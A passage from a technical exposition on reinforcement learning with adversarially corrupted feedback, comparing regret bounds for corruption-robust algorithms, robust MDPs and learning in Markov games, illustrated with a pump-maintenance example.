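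The regret is of order $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$, omitting other factors. The factor of $C$ multiplies $\sqrt T$ because the version that corrects the others keeps data from only about one episode in $C$. If it needs 500 episodes of data to rule out a bad action, collecting them takes about $500C$ episodes.

Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler algorithm, with $\bar C=\sqrt{T/(SA)}$, does at least as well as the layered algorithm on worst-case regret. The layered algorithm does better on easy problems with little corruption, where its regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

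Chen and colleagues removed the multiplication by treating every policy as an arm of a bandit. Their algorithm never permanently discards a policy. It keeps sampling each one with a probability that depends on how bad it looks, so a good policy that suffered from early corruption can recover. The regret is of order

$$\sqrt T+(1+C^p)(C^p+C^r),$$

where $C^p$ and $C^r$ are the totals for transitions and rewards. If only rewards are false, this is $\sqrt T+C^r$, and the squared term comes entirely from false transitions. However, the algorithm has to handle each policy separately. Ten-step episodes of the pump already have $2^{20}$, or about a million, deterministic policies.

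### Comparing learners by their rewards

Wei and colleagues also run several learners with different tolerances, but compare their total rewards instead of passing on lists of actions. Learner $i$ assumes that total corruption is at most $2^i$. The least tolerant learner assumes a limit of about $\sqrt T$, because smaller amounts of corruption don't change the order of the worst-case bound.

For a million episodes, the learners assume total corruption of roughly 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and so on. In each episode the algorithm picks one learner at random, with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, in the same order. If the total corruption is 5,000, the learner that assumes 8,192 runs in about one episode out of 16 and is exposed to only about 310 of it. That learner can therefore be designed to tolerate about $8{,}192/16=512$, plus a safety margin, instead of 8,192. The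 same calculation gives 512 for the learners that assume 2,048 and 4,096.

Dividing a learner's total reward by its share of the episodes estimates what it would have earned by running in every episode. If a less tolerant learner falls behind a more tolerant one by more than their regret bounds and chance allow, at least the lowest assumption about the amount of corruption must be wrong. The algorithm then drops the least tolerant learner and restarts with the others. If the lowest assumption is correct, the algorithm is very unlikely to drop that learner by mistake. The comparison also limits the damage from a misled learner, because the algorithm drops it once its loss becomes too large.

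Suppose the lowest current assumption is $2^k$ and the true corruption is larger. A learner whose assumption is just large enough runs in a share $\alpha\approx2^k/C$ of the episodes, so its regret is of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}+\alpha C$. Scaling this up to all episodes gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha T}+\alpha C}{\alpha}=\sqrt{\frac{TC}{2^k}}+C.$$

Since $2^k$ is at least about $\sqrt T$, the square root is at most $\sqrt{C\sqrt T}$. This is the geometric mean of $C$ and $\sqrt T$, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The total is therefore of order $\sqrt T+C$, and the learner doesn't need to know $C$ in advance.

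The learner must be chosen at random here. If the adversary knew which learner was about to run, it could use its whole corruption budget on that one, exposing it to far more corruption than it was designed to tolerate.

A more elaborate version achieves a bound of $\min(1/\Delta,\sqrt T)+C$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. It first identifies the policy that the least tolerant learner plays most often. It then keeps testing whether this policy outperforms a robust learner restricted to all the other policies. The refinement requires a single best policy, because a tie makes $\Delta$ equal to 0 and returns the bound to $\sqrt T+C$.

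Wei and colleagues note that $\sqrt T+C$ matches a lower bound from *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021). A simple example shows why regret of order $C$ is unavoidable. One of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the learner doesn't know which. For the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary shows a reward of 0.5 for both, which changes each reward by 0.5, for a total corruption of $C$. During these rounds the learner can't tell which action is better, so in at least one of the two possible environments it chooses the wrong action at least half the time on average, and its expected regret there is at least $C$.

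### How the published bounds compare

The table gives the bounds for $T=1{,}000{,}000$ episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP. Rewards are scaled so that regret can't exceed a million, and "empty" means that the bound is larger than this. Wei and colleagues cite three further bounds:

- Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*
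- Wei and Luo (2021), *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*
- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, whose bound requires an extra condition on the features that describe states and actions

| Algorithm | Order of the regret | $C=100$ | $C=1{,}000$ | $C=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$ | 111,000 | Empty | Empty |
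| Chen and colleagues | $\sqrt T+C^2$ | 11,000 | Empty | Empty |
| Cheung and colleagues | $(1+C)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 100,000 | 178,000 | 562,000 |
| Wei and Luo | $\sqrt T+C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 47,000 | 101,000 | 465,000 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$ | 10,000 | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt T+C$ | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

The papers don't all count corruption in the same way, so only large differences are meaningful. The omitted factors can also be larger than these differences. The version of UCBVI that Wei and colleagues use has a corruption term of $SA\cdot C$. For 100 states, four actions and $C=1{,}000$, that term is 400,000 and the other two are 20,000 and 40,000, so the bound is about 460,000 instead of 2,000, before including logarithms and powers of $H$. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little for an MDP of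 this size unless there are far more episodes.

Cheung et al. and Wei and Luo designed their methods for environments that drift. They measure performance by dynamic regret and difficulty by how much the environment changes over time. Corruption is a special case of drift, since each corrupted episode is a change away from the base MDP and back. Using a drift method for corruption is wasteful because the method has to allow for the old environment never returning.

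The penalty for using a drift method depends on when the corruption occurs. Lykouris and colleagues report that Wei and Luo also have a bound of order $\sqrt{LT}$ for $L$ switches between environments. If 1,000 corrupted episodes are isolated, they cause 2,000 switches, and the bound is about 45,000. If they form one block with the same false MDP, they cause only two switches, and the bound is about 1,400. For a permanent change, such as the pump's new bearing, drift methods are clearly better because the environment switches only once.

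### An adversary that sees the action

Attacks that steer a learner towards a chosen policy can require total changes of only order $\sqrt T$. This is consistent with a regret bound of $\sqrt T+C$ because the two results count changes differently. The attacker sees each action before deciding whether to falsify the feedback, and does so only when the learner departs from the target policy. The adversary of Wei and colleagues must set its changes for an episode before the learner chooses a policy. To punish every possible departure, it would have to alter the MDP in every episode. These changes would all count towards $C$ even if the learner never departed, so $C$ would grow in proportion to $T$.

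Chen and colleagues give a separate algorithm for an adversary that sees each action, with regret of order $\sqrt T+(C^p+C^r)^2$. Once total corruption reaches about $\sqrt T$, the same order that steering attacks require, this bound grows linearly in $T$ and no longer guarantees that the algorithm learns. Wei and colleagues note that for linear bandits, a term of order $C^2$ is unavoidable against this stronger adversary. The $\sqrt T+C$ bound therefore can't be relied on against an attacker who reacts to individual actions. Over a million episodes, such an attacker may need total corruption of only about 1,000 to steer the learner, apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem.

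### Learning with shared features

The standard methods for linear MDPs, which describe each state-action pair by $d$ features, use least squares. Least squares gives more influence to samples with large features, so corrupted samples with large features can outweigh many uncorrupted samples with small ones.

Wei and colleagues show this with a single feature. The reward is the feature times an unknown weight, whose true value is 1. In the first $C$ rounds, the learner chooses between features of 1 and −1, and the adversary makes the rewards look as though the weight were −1. In all later rounds, the learner chooses between features of $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, and the adversary leaves the rewards unaltered.

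If $C=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.0316$, each corrupted sample has as much influence as about 1,000 uncorrupted ones ($1/\epsilon^2$). The estimated weight therefore stays negative for about a million rounds after the attack. In each round, the learner picks $-\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$ and loses about 0.063, for a total of about 63,000. In general, the loss is of order $\sqrt{CT}$.

Widening the confidence interval doesn't help in this example. The two actions have features of the same size, so the wider interval gives both the same bonus, and the learner still chooses between them by the sign of the estimate. In a table, the uncorrupted rounds would have their own entries, which the early false data could not affect.

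For linear MDPs, the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues has regret of order $C^2\sqrt T$, which is sublinear only when $C$ is below about $T^{1/4}$, or about 32 for a million episodes. Wei and colleagues improve this to $\sqrt T+C^r$ with an efficient algorithm based on LSVI-UCB. Here $C^r$ is their root-mean-square total, not the total for rewards, so the bound matches the tabular one only if the corruption is spread evenly over the episodes.

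Their additive bound $\sqrt T+C$ for linear MDPs comes from a different algorithm, which is computationally inefficient and clips the data in a complicated way. The bound also scales poorly with the number of features. When they published it, they didn't know whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the same bound, or whether any algorithm could achieve an additive bound for the more general class of models they considered. They already had an efficient algorithm with an additive bound for linear bandits with a fixed action set.

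These results also apply when there is no attacker but the learner's model is slightly wrong. If the best linear model of the MDP has an error of 0.001, one can treat that error as a corruption of 0.001 in every episode. Over a million episodes, this adds about 1,000 to the bound, again ignoring the factors that depend on $d$ and $H$.

### When only transition corruption counts

The lower bound of order $C$ applies to regret in the base MDP. If regret is measured with the changed rewards instead, the learner in that example has no regret during the first $2C$ rounds, because both actions give 0.5. Jin and colleagues measure regret in the corrupted MDPs and achieve a bound of order $\sqrt T+C^P$, where $C^P$ is the total transition corruption. An adversary can choose new losses in every episode without increasing this bound.

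Suppose the transitions never change but the losses change by 0.1 in each of a million episodes. Ignoring other factors, Jin and colleagues' bound is about 1,000, while Wei and colleagues' result, converted to the same benchmark, gives about 101,000. When regret is measured in the base MDP, both bounds are about 101,000. Jin and colleagues' result therefore implies Wei and colleagues' $\sqrt T+C$ bound, but the reverse is not true.

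The algorithm widens the confidence intervals for transition probabilities by an amount proportional to $C^P/n$ and then optimises over occupancy measures. Widening alone is not enough under bandit feedback, where the learner estimates each loss by dividing the observed value by an upper bound $u$ on the probability of a visit. The bound is valid for the base transitions, but the actual probability in a corrupted episode can exceed it. Suppose $u=0.01$, the loss is 0.6, and corruption raises the actual probability to 0.11. The learner records a loss of 60 on a visit and 0 otherwise, so its estimate averages 6.6 instead of 0.6. A state on the best policy's path can then look much worse than it is, and the learner avoids it.

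To correct for this, the algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss, with a larger bonus for states the learner is unlikely to visit. Ideally the bonus would be the corruption in the current episode divided by $u$. The remaining error would then depend on how often the learner visits the state instead of how often the best policy does. Since the learner's planned probability of a visit is at most $u$, dividing by $u$ could no longer make the error large, and each state would add at most $C^P$ to the regret.

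The algorithm is given the total corruption, $C^P$, but not the amount in each episode, which is at most $2H$. The worst case is therefore equivalent to $C^P/(2H)$ fully corrupted episodes. For each state, the algorithm adds a bonus of $4H/u$ in the first $C^P/(2H)$ episodes in which $u$ lies in a given range, such as 1/8 to 1/4, and none afterwards. The bonus may be wrong in any one episode, but the bonuses are large enough in total.

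Jin and colleagues then remove the need to know $C^P$ with a general method that runs several copies of an algorithm and learns which to follow. If the losses are mostly drawn from one fixed distribution, a refined version achieves

$$\min\left(\sqrt T,\ U+\sqrt{UC^L}\right)+C^P,$$

where $C^L$ is the total corruption of the losses and $U$ is small when good and bad actions differ clearly. With $U=100$ and $C^L=1{,}000$, the part before $C^P$ is 416 instead of 1,000. This version does need to know $C^P$.

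*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, from June 2026, gives a bound of the same form, $U+\sqrt{UC}$, for a method that directly updates the action probabilities in each state. Such methods often need less computation than those that optimise over occupancy measures. The adversary can corrupt only the losses, while the transitions are unknown but fixed.

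Under bandit feedback, $U$ is of order $H^2S^4A\log^2(T)/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best action and another action in the same state. If the pump starts sound, ten-step episodes have 19 combinations of step and state, and the smallest gap is 0.2. For a million episodes, $U$ is about 25 billion even without constant factors, while the regret can't exceed 10 million. At this scale, only the paper's separate $\sqrt T$ bound for arbitrary losses is informative.

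### One altered state in every episode

All these bounds are useful only when the corruption is rare or small. If an adversary corrupts a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes, $C$ is about $\varepsilon T$, and the average regret no longer has to tend to zero. For the pump, with four state-action pairs, corrupting 1% of the episodes adds about 0.04 to the bound on average regret per episode, whose maximum is 1. With 100 states and four actions, it adds 4, so the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret and guarantees nothing.

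Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that full control of a single state in every episode is also enough to make these bounds linear. A method designed for drifting environments does no better, because the environment may switch after every episode.

The learner may lose little even when the bound guarantees nothing. If the altered state is a dead end that the learner soon avoids, the adversary may do almost no harm while $C$ grows by up to 2 per episode.

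For the pump's rigged meter, however, the linear term describes a real loss. The meter gives the same false reading in every episode, and the learner has no accurate reading to compare it with. No algorithm can tell from these data whether a worn pump really earns 0.9, so none can guarantee low regret both when it does and when it doesn't. If an adversary changes the transitions only at a few known steps, the algorithms of Schlisselberg and colleagues avoid the additive corruption term, however large the changes are.

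## When to plan for the worst case instead

If an adversary can interfere in every episode, a learner may have no practical way to do nearly as well as the best policy. The user can instead aim for a minimum expected return that holds whatever the adversary does. If the user knows the limits on how the adversary can change the transitions, they can compute a policy with this guarantee before learning starts. Without that knowledge, a learner can treat the adversary as an opponent in a game and try to earn at least the game's minimax value on average.

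### A set of possible transitions

In a *robust MDP*, each state-action pair has an uncertainty set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of next-state distributions instead of a single one. The value of a policy is its expected return when an adversary picks the worst distribution from every set, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest such value. The main references are Iyengar (2002), *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The robust Bellman operator differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum:

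$$(\mathcal T_{\mathcal U}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. An ordinary planner chooses the risky action because its expected reward is 0.8. If an adversary can move up to 0.3 of the probability from one outcome to the other, the risky action's expected reward falls to 0.5 in the worst case, so a robust planner chooses the safe action. The robust planner prefers the safe action whenever the adversary can move more than 0.2 of the probability.

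Even with many next states, the worst distribution in a set of this kind is easy to find. The adversary takes probability from the most valuable next state, then the second most valuable, and so on until it has taken 0.3, and gives all of it to the least valuable.

Planning for the worst case doesn't always change the policy. Suppose the chance that a running pump wears out can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The worst case is 0.3, which lowers the guaranteed value of a sound pump from 8.47 to 7.87, but the best policy is still to run a sound pump and service a worn one. Even if the adversary can set the chance anywhere between 0 and 1, this policy is still the best and guarantees an expected return of 5.26.

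### Why changing transitions no longer matter

The robust operator is a contraction, like the ordinary one. If the entries of two tables differ by at most $d$, their average next-state values under any fixed distribution $p$ also differ by at most $d$. Let $p'$ be the worst distribution for the second table. The first table's minimum average can't exceed its average under $p'$, which is at most $d$ above the second table's minimum. Swapping the tables gives the same limit in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma d$.

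Value iteration therefore converges to a unique fixed point, whatever the sets are. This fixed point is the true worst-case value only if the sets are also *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices for other pairs or at later times. The condition is needed because the operator takes a separate minimum for each pair.

When the transitions change in ordinary value iteration, the fixed point moves. Here a single operator covers every distribution in the sets, so the fixed point stays where it is. Let $V$ be the worst-case value of a stationary policy $\pi$. For every distribution $p$ in the set for $s$ and $\pi(s)$,

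$$V(s)\le R(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s').$$

This inequality also holds at each later state, even if $p$ has changed. Applying it over $n$ steps shows that the expected return is at least $V(s)$ minus a remainder of order $\gamma^n$. The guarantee therefore holds even if the adversary changes the distribution at every step in response to the learner's latest action.

Iyengar also proves that changing the distribution from one time to the next doesn't help the adversary against a stationary policy, because using the same distribution every time is just as damaging. For the pump, the worst response is a constant 0.3.

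If the adversary has to pick one distribution and keep it, the learner can do better than a stationary policy by learning which one the adversary picked. An operator who doesn't know the pump's wear rate but knows that it never changes should estimate it. A robust plan makes no use of what the learner could find out, so it makes most sense when the transitions may keep changing.

### Sets that link several choices

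Rectangularity is often unrealistic. If wear depends on the quality of the oil, for example, one bad delivery affects every state in which the pump runs, so the adversary can't choose good oil for one state and bad oil for another. The assumption also fails when the adversary has a single budget for all its changes.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that with general uncertainty sets, computing the worst case is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every instance. The best policy may also need to randomise and remember the history. A user can avoid this hard computation by replacing the true set with a rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee is still valid, because enlarging the set cannot improve the worst case, but it may be much lower than necessary.

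A less cautious option is *s-rectangularity*. The adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can share a limit. Suppose two risky actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the adversary can move 0.3 of the probability in total, which it must divide between them before it sees the learner's action. A learner that always takes the same risky action is guaranteed an expected reward of only 0.5. If it picks one of the two with equal probability, the adversary reduces the expected reward by only $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, to 0.65, which is better than the safe action's 0.6. If the adversary could move 0.3 for each action separately, randomising would not help, and the safe action would be best.

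*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) shows that solving these robust MDPs often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) had already described an algorithm that needs practically no extra computation when the sets are separate for every state-action pair.

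Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that these two kinds of rectangular set are the only tractable ones when the rewards are unrestricted. Special structure can still help with particular problems. For example, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, model transition probabilities as linear functions of shared factors, which could represent something like the oil.

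### Choosing the set

A set that is too large produces an overly cautious policy. In Lobel and Parr's example of a state worth 100, a set that allows 2% of the probability to move to a worthless state at every step lowers the guaranteed value to 34. That value is correct if an adversary moves that much probability at every step. But if the 2% only allows for estimation error, the errors are unlikely to be in the worst direction everywhere, and the plan may give up a lot of reward unnecessarily.

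A set that is too small leaves out things the adversary can do. The guarantee then weakens gradually instead of disappearing. If the actual distributions lie outside the sets by a probability of at most $\delta$, the earlier bound for altered transitions carries over, with $V$ now standing for the plan's worst-case values. The total loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{span}(V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

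If an operator plans for a wear rate of up to 0.3 and the true rate is 0.4, this loss is at most 0.71, so the sound pump is still worth at least 7.17. Its actual value is 7.35. The bound is much less reassuring when the span is large, as in the example with the worthless state.

A common way to choose the set is to estimate it from data. Iyengar uses all distributions $p$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le t,$$

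where $\hat p$ contains the observed frequencies. The left-hand side is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $p$ is from $\hat p$. For two possible outcomes, $n$ samples and 95% confidence, $t$ is about $3.84/(2n)$. If the risky action paid off in 8 of 10 trials, the set includes success probabilities down to about 0.52, and a robust planner chooses the safe action. After 80 successes in 100 trials, the lower end is 0.72, and the planner chooses the risky one.

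This construction assumes that the data come from one fixed, uncorrupted environment. Suppose the risky action succeeds half the time, but someone changes 30 of the 100 records from failure to success. The set still starts at 0.72, so it excludes the true value, and the planner takes an action worth 0.5 instead of one worth 0.6. Collecting more data with the same share of false records only narrows the set around the wrong value. Wiesemann and colleagues prove that, with confidence at least $1-\beta$, their policy does at least as well as its computed worst case, but this guarantee also requires genuine data.

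The remedy is to widen the set by the share of records that could be false. If that share is at most 0.3, the lower end falls from 0.72 to 0.42, and the planner chooses the safe action. As with the trimmed means for Q-learning, the user needs another source, such as an audit, to set a limit on the share of false records.

When rewards may be false, planning for the worst case helps only if the user knows which readings are less reliable. Suppose the owner of the rigged pump meter allows for an error of up to 0.5 in every reading. The worst case lowers every reward by 0.5 and therefore every policy's value by 5, so the order of the policies doesn't change and the plan is still to run a worn pump. If the owner knows that only the reading for running a worn pump is suspect, they can plan with a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.9 for that action, and servicing is the best choice again.

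### Learning a robust policy online

So far the planner has known the sets. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) note that most research on learning in robust MDPs assumes that the learner trains in the environment at the centre of the sets, typically a simulator, and must then perform well in any environment within them. This approach requires a reasonably accurate simulator. If an untrusted developer has altered the simulator, the sets may have the wrong centre and exclude the real environment.

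Appel and Kosoy instead study a learner that has to learn in the real environment, where the adversary is already choosing distributions from sets the learner doesn't know. Regret is measured against the *maximin value*, the best expected return a policy can guarantee given the true sets. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they prove a regret bound of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

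The algorithm picks policies that either have low regret or provide useful information about the sets. It predicts rewards using a procedure modelled on a prediction market, because the adversary can make predictions based on averages of past outcomes too optimistic by a constant amount per episode. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

This approach partly answers the objection that robust plans are too cautious. More than one description of the sets can be true at once. If the pump's chance of wear always stays between 0.1 and 0.3, it also stays between 0 and 1. If the learner's list of possible models includes the narrower range, its average reward will eventually be at least about as high as that range guarantees. The learner doesn't have to plan for wear rates the adversary never uses.

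### Playing against an unseen opponent

One can also describe the adversary as a second player. In a *Markov game*, the reward and the next state depend on both the learner's and the opponent's actions. The rules stay fixed, but the opponent can change its policy between episodes, so the learner faces a changing MDP. Tian and colleagues consider a learner that sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. Such a learner can't work out how the two players' actions determine the next state, even with unlimited data.

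The minimax value $V^*$ of a game is the return the learner can secure against the worst opponent policy. Its other name is the Nash value, because it is also the return when both players follow policies that neither could improve on alone. If the learner uses policy $\mu^k$ and the opponent uses $\nu^k$ in episode $k$, the *Nash-value regret* is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_1^*(s_k)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_k)\right).$$

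This benchmark avoids the exponential lower bound from the combination lock because it is easier to match than the best policy in hindsight. That policy enters the right code in every episode, and a learner can't match it without finding the code. But in the corresponding game, the opponent could also choose the correct press at random at every step. No policy could then open a lock with $H$ digits with probability above $2^{-H}$, so the minimax value includes almost none of the reward for opening it. A learner that never finds the code therefore has almost no Nash-value regret, even though it misses the reward.

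The algorithm of Tian and colleagues, V-OL, stores one value estimate per state and step instead of a table with an entry for every pair of actions. After the $t$-th visit to a state, it makes the update

$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V(s)+\alpha_t\left(r+V(s')+\beta_t\right),\qquad\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},$$

where $\beta_t$ is an optimistic bonus. Each state also has its own bandit algorithm, which chooses among the learner's actions and is designed for rewards that an adversary controls. It treats $r+V(s')$ as the reward for the chosen action.

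The parameter $G$ determines how quickly the learner forgets. After 1,000 visits with $H=10$, the latest sample has a weight of about 1% if $G=1$ and 9% if $G=10$. Apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $K$, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}.$$

With $G=1$, the setting used when the same algorithm controls both players, the bound is linear in $K$, so it guarantees nothing. Choosing $G$ to balance the two terms gives a bound of $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ for large $K$. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so it also holds against several cooperating opponents. The algorithm is also computationally efficient.

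Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 1.6 million for a million ten-step episodes with two states and two actions, while the maximum possible regret is 10 million.

### Taking advantage of a weak opponent

A learner can have no Nash-value regret and still earn much less than it could. Suppose the learner and the opponent each choose L or R at the same time, and the learner earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0.5, the minimax value. If the opponent always plays L, a learner that keeps choosing at random has no Nash-value regret, but it earns half of what it would by always playing L.

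V-OL can do better than its bound against a weak opponent, because the proof compares V-OL's rewards with the algorithm's optimistic estimates, which may stay well above the minimax value. But Tian and colleagues couldn't show that V-OL achieves the usual $\sqrt K$ regret when the opponent never changes its policy, so that the game is an ordinary MDP.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, address this with a more demanding benchmark, the *empirical Nash value*. It assumes the worst opponent behaviour at each state, but only among the policies $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^K$ that the opponent actually used:

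$$V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)=\max_{\mu}\min_{k\le K}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu,\;b\sim\nu_h^k(s)}\left[r_h(s,a,b)+V_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}(s')\right].$$

If the opponent always plays L, the empirical Nash value is 1. More generally, when the opponent's policy is fixed, empirical Nash-value regret equals regret against the best policy.

In a series of two-step pump episodes, an opponent could set the chance of wear, $w$, anywhere between 0 and 1, but keeps it between 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.2. Always running the pump earns $2-0.6w$.

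| Benchmark | Chance of wear it uses | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Nash value | 1 | 1.40 |
| Empirical Nash value | 0.3 | 1.82 |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight | 0.2 on average | 1.88 |

The empirical benchmark can fall sharply after a single unusual episode. If the opponent in the matching game plays L in 9,999 episodes and R in one, the minimum covers both actions, so the empirical Nash value drops from 1 to 0.5. Always playing L would still have earned an average of 0.9999 per episode. The formula also takes a separate minimum at each state, as in a rectangular robust MDP, so it can combine the opponent's worst behaviour from different episodes.

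Liu and colleagues use a version of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into epochs and restarts the state's bandit algorithm at the start of each epoch. Each epoch is $1+\eta$ times as long as the last. For a fixed $\eta$, the regret is of order $\eta C_\nu+\sqrt{K/\eta}$, where $C_\nu$ measures how much the opponent's policies vary, so the best $\eta$ is larger when the opponent's policies vary less.

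A second layer restarts the whole procedure when it detects changes, so the user doesn't have to know $C_\nu$. The final bound is

$$\min\left(\sqrt K+(C_\nu K)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches policy. Over a million episodes, and without the other factors, this is about 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 2,000 for $C_\nu=1{,}000$ and at most about 11,000 in the worst case.

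### Value estimates that lag behind

The same researchers' later paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), explains why methods of this kind have trouble improving on $K^{2/3}$ regret in the worst case. In its two-step example, the learner visits the same state at step 2 in every episode and has only one action there. The opponent sets the loss in that state to 0 for the first $K-K^{2/3}$ episodes and to 1 for the rest.

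With a million episodes, the loss is 0 in the first 990,000 and 1 in the last 10,000. The learner estimates it with a running average, which reaches only 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimates add up to about 50, compared with actual losses of 10,000. The learner uses these estimates as feedback for the first step, so it greatly underestimates the loss from moving to that state.

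Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the learner effectively relies on its last $W$ observations, slow adaptation costs about $W$ and relearning costs about $K/\sqrt W$. For a million episodes, this gives the following costs:

| $W$ | Slow adaptation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 |

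The best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$, which gives a total regret of order $K^{2/3}$. Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound from this for epoch-based V-learning with a fixed $\eta$. The bound holds even if the opponent switches policy at most once, but it doesn't cover the version of the algorithm that restarts when it detects a change.

The new algorithm starts with a large collection of tables whose entries stay fixed, instead of keeping a running estimate. Each table predicts the remaining loss from every state and has its own action probabilities. After each episode, the algorithm compares each table's prediction for every visited state with the loss at that step plus the table's prediction for the next state. It then reduces the weight of tables whose predictions were too low.

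The learner then has to combine the policies of many tables. Using the same weights in every state could make the predictions at successive steps inconsistent. Following the most optimistic table in each state would remove this inconsistency, but that table may have a very small overall weight, which makes the feedback noisy. Before each episode, the algorithm therefore solves an optimisation problem to find weights for each state that keep both the inconsistency and the noise small, whatever transitions the opponent causes.

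The result is an empirical Nash-value regret of order

$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The opponent can know the algorithm and see the learner's policy before choosing its own. Liu and colleagues disclose that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, helped to develop parts of the algorithm and the proofs.

The number of tables makes the algorithm impractical. The paper's upper limit on this number is $(HK+1)^S$, where $S$ counts the states at different steps separately. A ten-step pump episode that starts with a sound pump has 19 such states, so for a million episodes the limit is about $10^{133}$. The algorithm's regret bound in this case is about 850,000, roughly half of V-OL's 1.6 million. The advantage grows only as $K^{1/6}$, so doubling it takes 64 times as many episodes. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt K$ regret is an open question.

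Appel and Kosoy had already proved a $\sqrt T$ regret bound, but for a weaker benchmark. Their adversary can respond to the learner's current action, so their benchmark for the matching game is 0 instead of 0.5. Low regret against 0 doesn't imply low regret against 0.5.

### What each guarantee gives the user

| Method | What the user must supply | What the learner can be sure of | Practical to compute? |
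|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planning | Rewards and uncertainty sets | The worst-case value, from the first episode | Yes, for rectangular sets |
| Appel and Kosoy | A class of possible sets | The maximin value, minus regret of order $\sqrt T$ | No |
| V-OL | No limits on the opponent | The Nash value, minus regret of order $K^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| V-learning with adaptive restarts | No limits on the opponent | The empirical Nash value, minus regret between $\sqrt K$ and $K^{2/3}$ | Yes |
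| Weighted loss tables | No limits on the opponent | The empirical Nash value, minus regret of order $\sqrt K$ | No |

Robust planning is the natural choice if the user can justify the uncertainty sets, especially when poor performance during learning would be dangerous. It also covers an adversary that reacts to every action. The game algorithms need less prior knowledge, but they may earn much less reward than the benchmark in early episodes, and they require the opponent to fix its policy before each episode.

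Any of these guarantees can be nearly useless if the worst case is bad enough. In the two-step pump episodes, the Nash value is 1.4 out of a possible 2, which may be acceptable. In the combination lock, an algorithm can meet its guarantee without ever opening the lock. Before choosing a method, a user should estimate the worst-case value and, if it is too low, look for ways to restrict the adversary.

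The game algorithms also assume that the rewards the learner sees are real, so they offer no protection against the rigged meter.
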